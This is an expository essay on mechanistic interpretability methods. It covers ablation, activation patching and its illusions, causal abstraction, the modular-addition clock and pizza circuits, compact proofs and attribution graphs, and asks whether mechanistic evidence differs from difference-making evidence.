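Researchers disagree about whether probing belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that observe and those that intervene, and note that many researchers now count probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. Under the broader use, an association counts as mechanistic if it is found inside the model, so that use does not help decide whether mechanistic evidence differs from difference-making evidence.

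### Which kind of evidence this is

Ablation and patching provide about the purest difference-making evidence there is that a component affects the output. The researcher sets the activation directly, so no confounder can determine both the activation and the output, and the change reaches the output only through that activation. But the claim has to include the conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. An intervention that makes the model refuse more often supports the claim that changing those activations changes refusals on the prompts tested. It doesn't establish that those activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist if harmful requests are worded differently.

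The same experiment can be evidence of a mechanism for a different claim, that the difference between two prompts causes the difference between two outputs. In the worked example, the patching effect b(a(X) − a(Y)) is zero unless the change of prompt changes the activation *and* the activation affects the output. Patching therefore tests both links together, and for the same pair of prompts, so it avoids the problem of the invented drug that lowered cholesterol only in people whom cholesterol didn't harm. Zero ablation tests only the second link, so it picks out the component that is always active, which isn't on the path from the change in the prompt to the change in the output.

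So patching gives fuller evidence of a mechanism between input and output than ablation does, although both intervene on the same component. This favours the critics who say that evidence of a mechanism is difference-making evidence about intermediate steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, requiring an explanation to identify a continuous, step-by-step causal chain rather than statistical correlations. Patching one component identifies one step of such a chain, and researchers find the others by patching more components.

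Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out confounding in medicine, but it has a different use in neural networks. Researchers can find out whether changing a prompt changes a network's output by running both prompts, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did, so they don't need evidence of a mechanism to establish the effect for those two prompts. Patching may still help them predict what the model will do with other prompts or decide which part to alter.

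Patching could also be said to show how a part contributes to the working of a whole, which philosophers call constitutive relevance. The experiments resemble those on rats. Noising gives the network its normal input and disables a part, and denoising withholds the normal input and activates the part. On the revised account by Craver and colleagues, such experiments show that the part lies causally between an input and an output. That account fits a network better than a rat, because the order of the computation is known exactly. The exception is the step from a head's output to the residual stream, because the output is one of the terms that add up to the stream, much as one person's unemployment is part of the unemployment rate. No experiment is needed to show this, since the step is addition.

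A head's contribution to the result depends on which other heads are intact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the circuit for the task with the names, using values from prompts with three names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when it wasn't. The researchers also found a backup head whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the main heads that supply the name. A kidney compensates in a similar way when a surgeon removes the other one, but in a network researchers can measure each combination separately. They can't measure all of them, since 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 subsets.

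### Exact effects and sampled prompts

Averaging results over many prompts, as researchers usually do, doesn't turn an intervention into a statistical association, any more than it does in a randomised trial. The evidence is better than a trial's in one respect, because researchers can observe the same prompt both with and without the intervention. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a statin at the same time, so a trial can only estimate the average effect across groups. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the effect of a component can be computed exactly for one prompt and one replacement. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same weights will get the same number, apart from rounding.

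Researchers are sampling when they choose prompts and replacements to draw conclusions about a task in general. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that they varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Averaging over many prompts can still give a precise estimate of a single connection's mean effect. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, the average over 100 independently chosen prompts has a standard error of 0.05.

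The circuits that researchers assemble from such averages are much less stable. Méloux and colleagues drew new samples from their prompts 100 times and looked for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.799, just under the 0.8 that they tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Much of this instability must come from something other than variation between prompts. Exact patching of every connection is slow, so these circuits rely on fast approximations, whose relative variation was about twice that of exact patching or more. Researchers then use a cut-off to decide which connections belong to the circuit, so a small change in a score near the cut-off adds or removes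 a connection. The choice of method also matters. For one task in one model, using the median of the scores instead of their sum, and activation patching instead of mean ablation, produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. Researchers should therefore report how often they find a circuit again, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

More prompts and better approximations can reduce these errors. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) present a method that makes circuits more stable across batches of prompts from the same source. But they also find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits for the same task. Researchers running a statin trial can at least specify which patients they are studying, whereas a task such as naming the person who receives the book can be phrased in countless ways,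 with no obvious list to sample from. Even if researchers measure the effect exactly for every prompt in one template, the average may still describe only that template.

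## When an intervention works but the mechanism claim is wrong

An activation patch can change a network's answer on every prompt researchers try without showing how the network normally arrives at its answers. The patch shows what the output depends on under intervention, but a claim about the mechanism is usually about how the network runs without one. Since 2023, several studies have found cases where researchers could easily mistake one for the other.

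### A patch that opens an unused route

Researchers often patch less than a whole component. An activation is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers think that networks represent a property, such as whether a word is plural, as a *direction* in this space, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. If r is the activation on the receiving prompt, d the activation on the donor prompt, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

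r + ((d − r) · v) v,

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a successful intervention can mislead. A network has three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, and outputs h2 + h3.

| Hidden number | Receiving prompt | Donor prompt | Effect on the output |
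|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | Adds its value |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | Adds its value |

The output is 0 on the receiving prompt and 1 on the donor prompt, and h3 accounts for the whole difference. Suppose we patch along the unit direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The dot product of the donor activation with this direction is 2/√2 = √2, and √2 times the direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is therefore (1, 1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, as it would on the donor prompt. But h3 is still 0. The patch has taken the difference between the prompts from h1, which cannot affect the output, and put it into h2, which is normally the same on both prompts.

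Reversing the patch doesn't reveal the mistake. If we run the donor prompt and replace the value along the same direction with the one from the receiving prompt, the activation becomes (1, −1, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0. The direction now looks both sufficient and necessary for the answer. We can find the mistake by patching the three numbers separately, because only h3 changes the output.

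Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem and found an instance of it in GPT-2 small. They used the prompts about Anna, Ben and the book, in which some heads pass on the position of the repeated name and later heads use it to choose the other name. If researchers patch in the position signal from the same sentence with "Ben and Anna" at the start, the model should wrongly answer "Ben".

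Makelov and colleagues searched the ninth layer's MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, for a single direction whose patch had this effect. Earlier work had found, however, that this MLP contributes very little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers, which a weight matrix then turns into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the 3,072 numbers have no effect on anything later. They measured how much of the original logit difference between "Anna" and "Ben" each patch removed.

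| Patch in the MLP | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for "Anna", but replacing only their component along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, so finding such a direction is poor evidence of what the MLP has learned.

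The same method worked in the residual stream after that layer. Patching along the direction it found removed 140.7 per cent of the logit difference, so on average "Ben" had the higher logit. The effect was still 127.5 per cent after the researchers took out the part of the direction that the main heads supplying the name cannot use. The direction also resembled the one those heads respond to most strongly.

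Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large fall in the logit difference can be unimportant, since lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent halves the difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to such a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer.

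Wu and colleagues also show that the test in the table can reject a correct direction. In Makelov and colleagues' original toy network, an input x gives the hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3. The signal runs through h3, but patching only the part of h3's direction that can affect the output gives 20 per cent of the full effect. The arithmetic is correct, but the same calculation gives 40 per cent for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so the test rejects both. Makelov and colleagues describe a slightly different version, which rescales that part of the direction to length 1 before patching. Both directions then keep their full effect, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in so small a network. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because patching the whole MLP gave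 an independent check.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers use *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to locate facts, then changed the weights of an MLP so that the model gave a different answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. Edits worked even in layers where, according to the tracing, the fact was not stored.

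Makelov and colleagues explain this by the same kind of unused route. The edit adds the product of two lists of numbers, a and b, to the MLP's weights. An activation x then produces the extra output (b · x)a, which is always a multiple of a. A patch along a single direction also adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the output, so the two interventions are closely related. In GPT-2 XL, they could often approximate an edit by an intervention along one direction. They scored each intervention from 0, for no rise in the probability of the new answer, to 1, for complete certainty. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, every score fell below 0.001.

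An edit can work by creating a route through an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. Similarly, a statin lowers the cholesterol of someone whose level is high because of her diet, but this doesn't show that an overactive enzyme had raised it. The possibility of such edits doesn't show that tracing locates facts wrongly, because tracing and editing answer different questions.

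### Controls for the size of the disturbance

Ablating a component removes what it computed and also disturbs the numbers that later layers receive. The network might do badly after any disturbance of the same size at that point. Surgeons who experiment on animals deal with a similar problem by performing sham operations, in which they open up some of the animals but leave the organ in place.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for ablation experiments on neural networks. Suppose a block's output is (3, 1, 0) and its average output is (1, 1, 2). Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, which adds (−2, 0, 2) to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, such as (0, 2, −2). This change has the same size and enters at the same place, but its direction is unrelated to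 what the block computed. If both changes reduce the network's performance equally, the drop under mean ablation is not evidence that the network needed the block's particular output.

Kousar and Zia tested this on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which go through the parts of an image in order and keep a running memory. The smallest model classifies 82.19 per cent of 50,000 test images correctly. Ablating one of its twelve blocks lowers its accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and by 0.34 on average. For each block, they averaged the control over ten shuffles. Across the twelve blocks, the controls lowered accuracy by an average of 0.016 points more than the ablations did (90 per cent interval from 0.044 points more to 0.016 less). Ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than the control for only one block.

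Ablating attention blocks lowered performance by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.18 for Mamba blocks. The controls show nearly the same pattern, so the network is more sensitive to any disturbance at the attention blocks' positions. Without the controls, a researcher might have concluded that what the attention blocks compute matters more. Kousar and Zia cannot tell whether the difference in sensitivity is due to block type or depth, since the Mamba blocks come first in each stage of MambaVision.

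A control that always matched the ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia also tried the shuffling control on two image classifiers that use only attention. Ablating a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control in one network and up to 1.0 point more in the other. But shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, and in the first layer of one of these networks the control did 10.1 points of damage while the ablation did 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test with a control that keeps each value in its place but flips some of the signs, and got much the same result.

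The MambaVision result is also less dramatic than it first looks, because when ablating a block does only 0.1 points of damage, there is little room for a difference from the control. Relative to the damage, the part specific to what the block computed was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, compared with 0.24 and 0.91 in the two attention-only networks (0 means the controls reproduce all the damage). These are all image classifiers, and the balance may be different in language models. But the alternative explanation is possible for any ablation, and few of the studies described so far would have detected it.

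### Parts that cover for one another

Ablation can also make a part look unused even though the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that some later components of large language models are normally inactive but become active when a researcher ablates an earlier one. The backup head in GPT-2 small and the zebrafish proteins that made up for a missing one are similar cases.

Kousar and Zia measured how much single ablations can underestimate the effect of removing a group of blocks. In the smallest MambaVision model, the losses from ablating the six attention blocks one at a time add up to about 3 percentage points, but ablating all six together causes a loss of 20.6 points, 6.96 times as much. For the six Mamba blocks, the separate losses add up to about 1 point, and the joint loss is 3.9 points. Across the three sizes of the model, removing a whole group caused 3.7 to 8.4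 times the loss expected from adding up the single ablations.

Some of the extra damage from removing a group of blocks together could come from several disturbances pushing the residual stream the same way. To check, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for every block in a stage, which preserves how the disturbances line up. These controls did only 2.52 times as much damage together as separately for the attention blocks and 1.62 times for the Mamba blocks, so most of the extra damage from removing a group came from losing what the blocks computed. But of the four pairs of blocks with the strongest extra damage, only one clearly exceeded its control.

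As a group, the blocks' outputs matter to the network, although ablating the blocks one at a time had shown almost no effect specific to them. The results don't show whether all the blocks hold the same information from the start or some take over only when others fail. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the remaining blocks do before and after an ablation.

### Errors that more prompts do not remove

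Circuits such as those that Méloux and colleagues found to be unstable are usually found with a fast approximation called *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. For example, if the output is a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

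*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a term for the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the example, the curvature is 2 and the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact. In a real network, the term only brings the estimate closer, because the curvature also changes along the way.

Zhang and Wang found that the error in the estimates comes mainly from the parts of the network after the component being patched, rather than from the component's own curvature, which is easy to calculate. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang's method reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in a model with 8 billion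 parameters.

Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling error, but if attribution patching underestimates a component's effect on most prompts, that component will look too weak however many prompts researchers use. A circuit could then be stable from one sample to the next and still omit a component that matters.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Some researchers make a stronger claim than that certain parts matter. They propose an algorithm and claim that the network carries it out. *Causal abstraction* is a way of testing such claims. The researcher

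1. writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables,
2. chooses a mapping that pairs each variable with something in the network's activations, such as a direction,
3. replaces the paired activation on one prompt with its value on another, and
4. checks whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For the prompts about the book, one algorithm finds whether the repeated name comes first or second, then gives the name in the other position. In the sentence where Anna comes first and Ben is repeated, replacing the position of the repeated name with its value from a prompt where that name comes first changes the algorithm's answer to "Ben". The network passes if it also answers "Ben" after the corresponding replacement.

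Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a direction that holds this variable. They reached 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream after the ninth layer and 4 per cent in that layer's MLP. No single attention head in the layer scored above 0 per cent. Together, the two heads singled out in earlier work scored less than 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the information jointly, which patching them one at a time would have missed.

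High accuracy is evidence for the algorithm only if the mapping is not too flexible. Consider an invented network that receives two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Its first hidden layer only copies the bits. Someone proposes that this layer already computes V, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. If any mapping is allowed, they can label the layer's four possible states as follows.

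| State of the layer | V | First bit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

To replace V on the input (0, 1) with its value on the input (1, 1), we keep the first bit at 0 and set V to 0. The state with those labels is (0, 0), and when we insert it, the network answers 0, as the algorithm predicts. The same works for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But the bits were compared when the labels were assigned, not by the layer. A rival algorithm, in which the layer holds the first bit and a later step compares it with the second, also scores 100 per cent at the same layer.

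Sutter and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that, with no restriction on the mapping, researchers can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only directions or other linear mappings, which can do much less of the computation themselves. This precaution is not enough, because the misleading patches in GPT-2 small were along a single direction. The algorithm itself can also be trivial. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would transfer the answer from one fact to another, using a single pair of facts each time. Wu and colleagues object that the result fits an algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer, and that such an algorithm fits any model that gives an answer. They recommend training the mapping on many examples and testing it on others, which would show whether the mapping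 captures something more general.

### What a successful patch leaves open

A successful patch shows that inserting an activation is enough to change the answer on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the network needs that activation, because another part may be able to have the same effect, as in the artificial network that Khemais constructed. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that whether an activation is enough depends on the prompt that receives the patch. It might be enough on one prompt only because the rest of the network is already close to giving that answer.

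A successful intervention on one part of a network doesn't show that no other part would have worked, or that the researcher's way of dividing up the network is the only one possible. Joshi and colleagues call the explanations that available experiments cannot tell apart an *equivalence class*. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Experiments on a network may likewise narrow the possible mechanisms to a class without singling out one of them.

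A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often hope these features are the units the model itself uses. In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Steering a model with one of these features may well change its behaviour, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit.

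In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu think papers should name their *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. They also want papers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed, which is similar to what economists already expect of each other. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the components under study must account for all the causal paths, the patch must not activate a path that is normally unused, and the output measure must capture the behaviour in question. Components that compensate for one another violate the first, and the patch in the MLP of GPT-2 small violates the second.

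Lin and Liu examined ten papers from four areas of interpretability. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a measure, such as the effect of a patch, as support for a causal claim without separating the measure from the claim, and three did so in part. The two that kept them separate were both about the failings of existing methods.

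Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such section. This result adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text could hardly appear. The coders also disagreed a lot about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). The first audit included the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately and one person coded them. The audits therefore show that well-known papers have omitted these assumptions, but not how common the omission is. A missing section also doesn't mean that the causal claim is false.

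### One kind of evidence or two

The best argument that these are failures in using one kind of evidence starts from how researchers discovered them. They discovered the misleading direction in GPT-2 small by patching its parts separately and by patching the whole MLP. They removed several blocks at once and found that blocks compensate for one another. They added a disturbance of the same size and found that some damage has nothing to do with what a block computes. All of these experiments change something and measure the result. The original effects were also real. Patching along (1, 1, 0) in the network with three hidden numbers does change the output, and a claim limited to that would be correct.

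On this view, the mistake was to join two links that belong to different parts. Between the two prompts, h1 changes but doesn't affect the output, while h2 would affect the output but doesn't change. The direction (1, 1, 0) joins the change in h1 to the effect of h2. Patching along a direction can therefore bring back the problem with the invented drug, which lowered cholesterol only in people whom cholesterol didn't harm. Patching a whole component avoids this problem. The remedy is to find out whether both links hold in the same place, as a critic of the distinction would recommend in medicine.

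The same network provides the best case for treating mechanistic and difference-making evidence as distinct kinds. We can describe its hidden numbers by h1, h2 and h3, or equally by the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Patching along these directions from the donor prompt changes the output by +1, −1 and +1, which sum to the true difference of 1. On this second description, the network has three active routes, two of which cancel, and patching along (1, 1, 0) identifies one of them. Both descriptions predict the same result for every possible intervention on the hidden numbers, so no further intervention there can show which is right. If there is a fact about how the network really works, difference-making evidence hasn't settled it.

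Makelov and colleagues recognise this in their own toy network and call the distinction between its directions artificial. They think GPT-2 small is different for two reasons. First, redescribing its computation this way would mix numbers from the MLP with numbers from the residual stream, which are different components. Second, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a pair of routes that cancel, which they find implausible. The first reason concerns how the parts are arranged, and the second is a judgement about which explanation is more plausible. Neither is a measured effect of an intervention, and someone who separates mechanistic from difference-making evidence can fairly say that such reasons are what people have meant by evidence of parts and their organisation.

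A critic can reply that choosing which variables to study comes before any causal inference, whether in a statin trial or a neural network, and that nobody counts this choice as a separate kind of evidence. This seems right for most of these failures. Someone who neglects backup components or the size of a disturbance has done too few experiments, and would have needed to do more even with evidence of mechanisms. The reply is weaker for the misleading direction, because there the arrangement of the parts helped researchers decide which experiments to do. They knew before patching anything that at least 2,304 directions in the MLP could not affect the output, since its weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768.

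## Reading a network's weights and tracing its computation

Researchers can learn from the weights alone that some directions cannot affect a network's output, so neural networks look like the ideal place to find evidence of a mechanism without making a comparison. A biologist who finds a synapse has to stimulate it to learn what it does, but a researcher who finds a weight of 2 between two numbers in a network already knows that raising the first by 1 raises its contribution to the second by 2.

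That is still a claim about what would change if something else did, so reading a weight is a way to learn about difference-making without an experiment. But the claim covers only a single step. A network that does something interesting has thousands or billions of weights, and one of the best-studied small networks shows how much work it takes to get from knowing every weight to knowing how the network does its task.

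### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network has four attention heads followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delay that researchers call *grokking*.

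They concluded that the network adds by turning the hand of a clock. In their account it

1. turns each input a into an angle wa, stored as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the *frequency*,
2. combines the two inputs into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which takes products such as cos(wa)cos(wb),
3. gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, and
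4. adds up these scores for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would not be enough. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps are almost a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores about 1.4.

Two parts of this account came from measurements of the weights, which don't require running the trained network. The first concerns the table that turns each of the 113 numbers into a list of 128 values. Nanda and colleagues broke this table down into waves and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable, 5 of which mattered later in the network. The second concerns the matrix of weights that lead from the neurons to the answers. It can be described almost entirely with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each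 of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

The evidence for the second step came from running the network on every pair of inputs. Along each of the ten directions, the formulas explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations as a and b varied. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

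Nanda and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the computation and measuring the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing all frequencies except the five key ones from the output reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Removing any one of the five raised it significantly. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost nothing to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

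Nanda and colleagues list the ten directions under "mechanistic evidence" and the ablations under "correctness checks". But their mechanistic evidence includes the activations on all 12,769 input pairs, which show how the neurons respond as a and b vary. The weights they analysed show that the network represents its input numbers as angles and gets its answers by comparing angles. Without further work, the weights don't show what happens in between.

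### The step in the middle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another way to do the middle step. The "clock" network multiplies, as in the formulas above, while the "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle. The average of the points at angles wa and wb lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The MLP then doubles the angle. Unlike the clock method, this method loses the angle when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is the centre.

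Both methods start with the same angles and end by comparing an angle with that of each candidate answer, so the two parts that Nanda and colleagues read from the weights are consistent with either method. The frequency ablations don't distinguish the methods either, because both use those frequencies.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had checked the MLP's output for every input without explaining how it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues examined the weights of pizza networks for a clock with 59 hours and found that each neuron works mostly with one frequency. Each neuron shifts its incoming wave by some angle φ and its outgoing wave by almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

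This suggests that the neurons together estimate an area. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and the exact area under the curve, as φ goes once round the circle, is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score from the third step of the clock account. The weights had held the answer all along, but someone had to think of numerical integration before the pattern meant anything.

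The contrast between clock and pizza may itself be mistaken. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each kind from the earlier study and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. The points filled a disc, as averaging predicts, rather than all lying on its rim, as the clock account predicts. After analysing hundreds of further circuits, they concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. Conversely, Yip and colleagues had already found that the outputs of their pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), because a weaker wave of twice the frequency makes up for the pizza method's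 weakness.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the 2023 account was wrong about the second step even though its authors had every weight, every activation on every possible input, and successful ablations. The mistake would be understandable, because when a neuron cuts off the negative part of a sum of two waves, its output contains products of the waves. The neurons can therefore appear to multiply the waves although their inputs are sums. The claims in the account that rest on the weights have held up better, but they are less informative.

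### Proving what a network will do

A reading of the weights should let us predict what the network does on untried inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copy whatever they attend to. The researchers used this account to prove, from the weights, a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

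Running all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences proves a network's exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of how the network works. The aim is a proof that takes much less computation. One such proof relies on these networks consisting of three separate paths. If a network answers correctly on certain simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also answer correctly on mixtures of them. A still shorter proof uses the full account of attending and copying.

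| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full account | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

These are averages over the 151 networks, and the true accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The researchers set whatever the account doesn't explain to the worst value it could take, which they call "pessimal ablation". A mistaken account therefore makes the guarantee weaker but not false. This is an advantage over ordinary ablation, in which a mistaken account can pass because the researchers tried the wrong prompts.

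The drawback is that small unexplained errors add up. As an invented example, suppose the explained part of a network puts the correct answer 3 points ahead, and each unexplained part can shift the lead by at most 1. With two such parts, the lead is at least 1, so the answer is certain to be correct. With four, the lead could be as low as −1, so the researchers have to count the answer as wrong even if the errors nearly always cancel. Some of the short proofs that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent.

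Yip and colleagues met the same difficulty. Their rectangles miss the true area by 3 to 5 per cent, but the best bound they could prove quickly on that error was 48 to 70 per cent. They think the gap exists because they don't yet understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles offset each other. *Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a way to test any causal-mechanistic explanation of a network, but notes a trade-off between tight bounds and short proofs. The table shows how strong this trade-off is even in a network with one layer and one attention head.

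Researchers usually check that a circuit behaves like the whole network on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the two agree over a continuous region, such as every image that differs from a given one by less than some amount. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. They can also prove that the agreement holds when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values they could take for inputs in the region. One calculation then covers infinitely many ablations without anyone carrying them out. They report that in their experiments on image models, even infinitesimal changes broke the agreement for circuits found by sampling.

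Such a certificate shows that a circuit is enough, but not that it is the only one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six parts and outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

The parts v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The part v₁ alone gives this output on every input, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, though neither of those two is enough without the other. These two circuits have no part in common. Hadad and colleagues give v₁ the strongest guarantee of minimality because it is the smallest. A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but its size is no evidence that the network relies on v₁ rather than on v₂ and v₄. Even though we can see every part of this network, the question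 of which circuit is *the* mechanism may have no answer.

### Following a single prompt

Nobody has read the algorithm of a large language model off its weights in this way. *Attribution graphs*, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, are a more modest attempt to follow the computation for one prompt. Researchers build a replacement model, which substitutes features that are easier to interpret for some of the network's parts. They run it on the prompt and draw a graph of the active features, with lines showing how much each contributes to others and to the output. They then perturb some of the features in the original network to see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

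Drawing the graph's lines is a kind of reading, since in the simplest case a contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight. A feature with activation 3 and a weight of 2 adds 6 to the next feature. But a feature can contribute without making a difference. If the next feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 4, and it receives 6 from one feature and 5 from another, removing either one alone leaves it active. The graph would show both contributions correctly but would be misleading as a prediction of what an ablation would do.

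The graph also describes the replacement model, so it is evidence about the original only if the two compute their answers in similar ways. Full access to the original network's weights doesn't settle whether they do, because the features are the researchers' own construction. Researchers have to test this by perturbing the original, so the argument depends much more on interventions here than it does for the small adding network.

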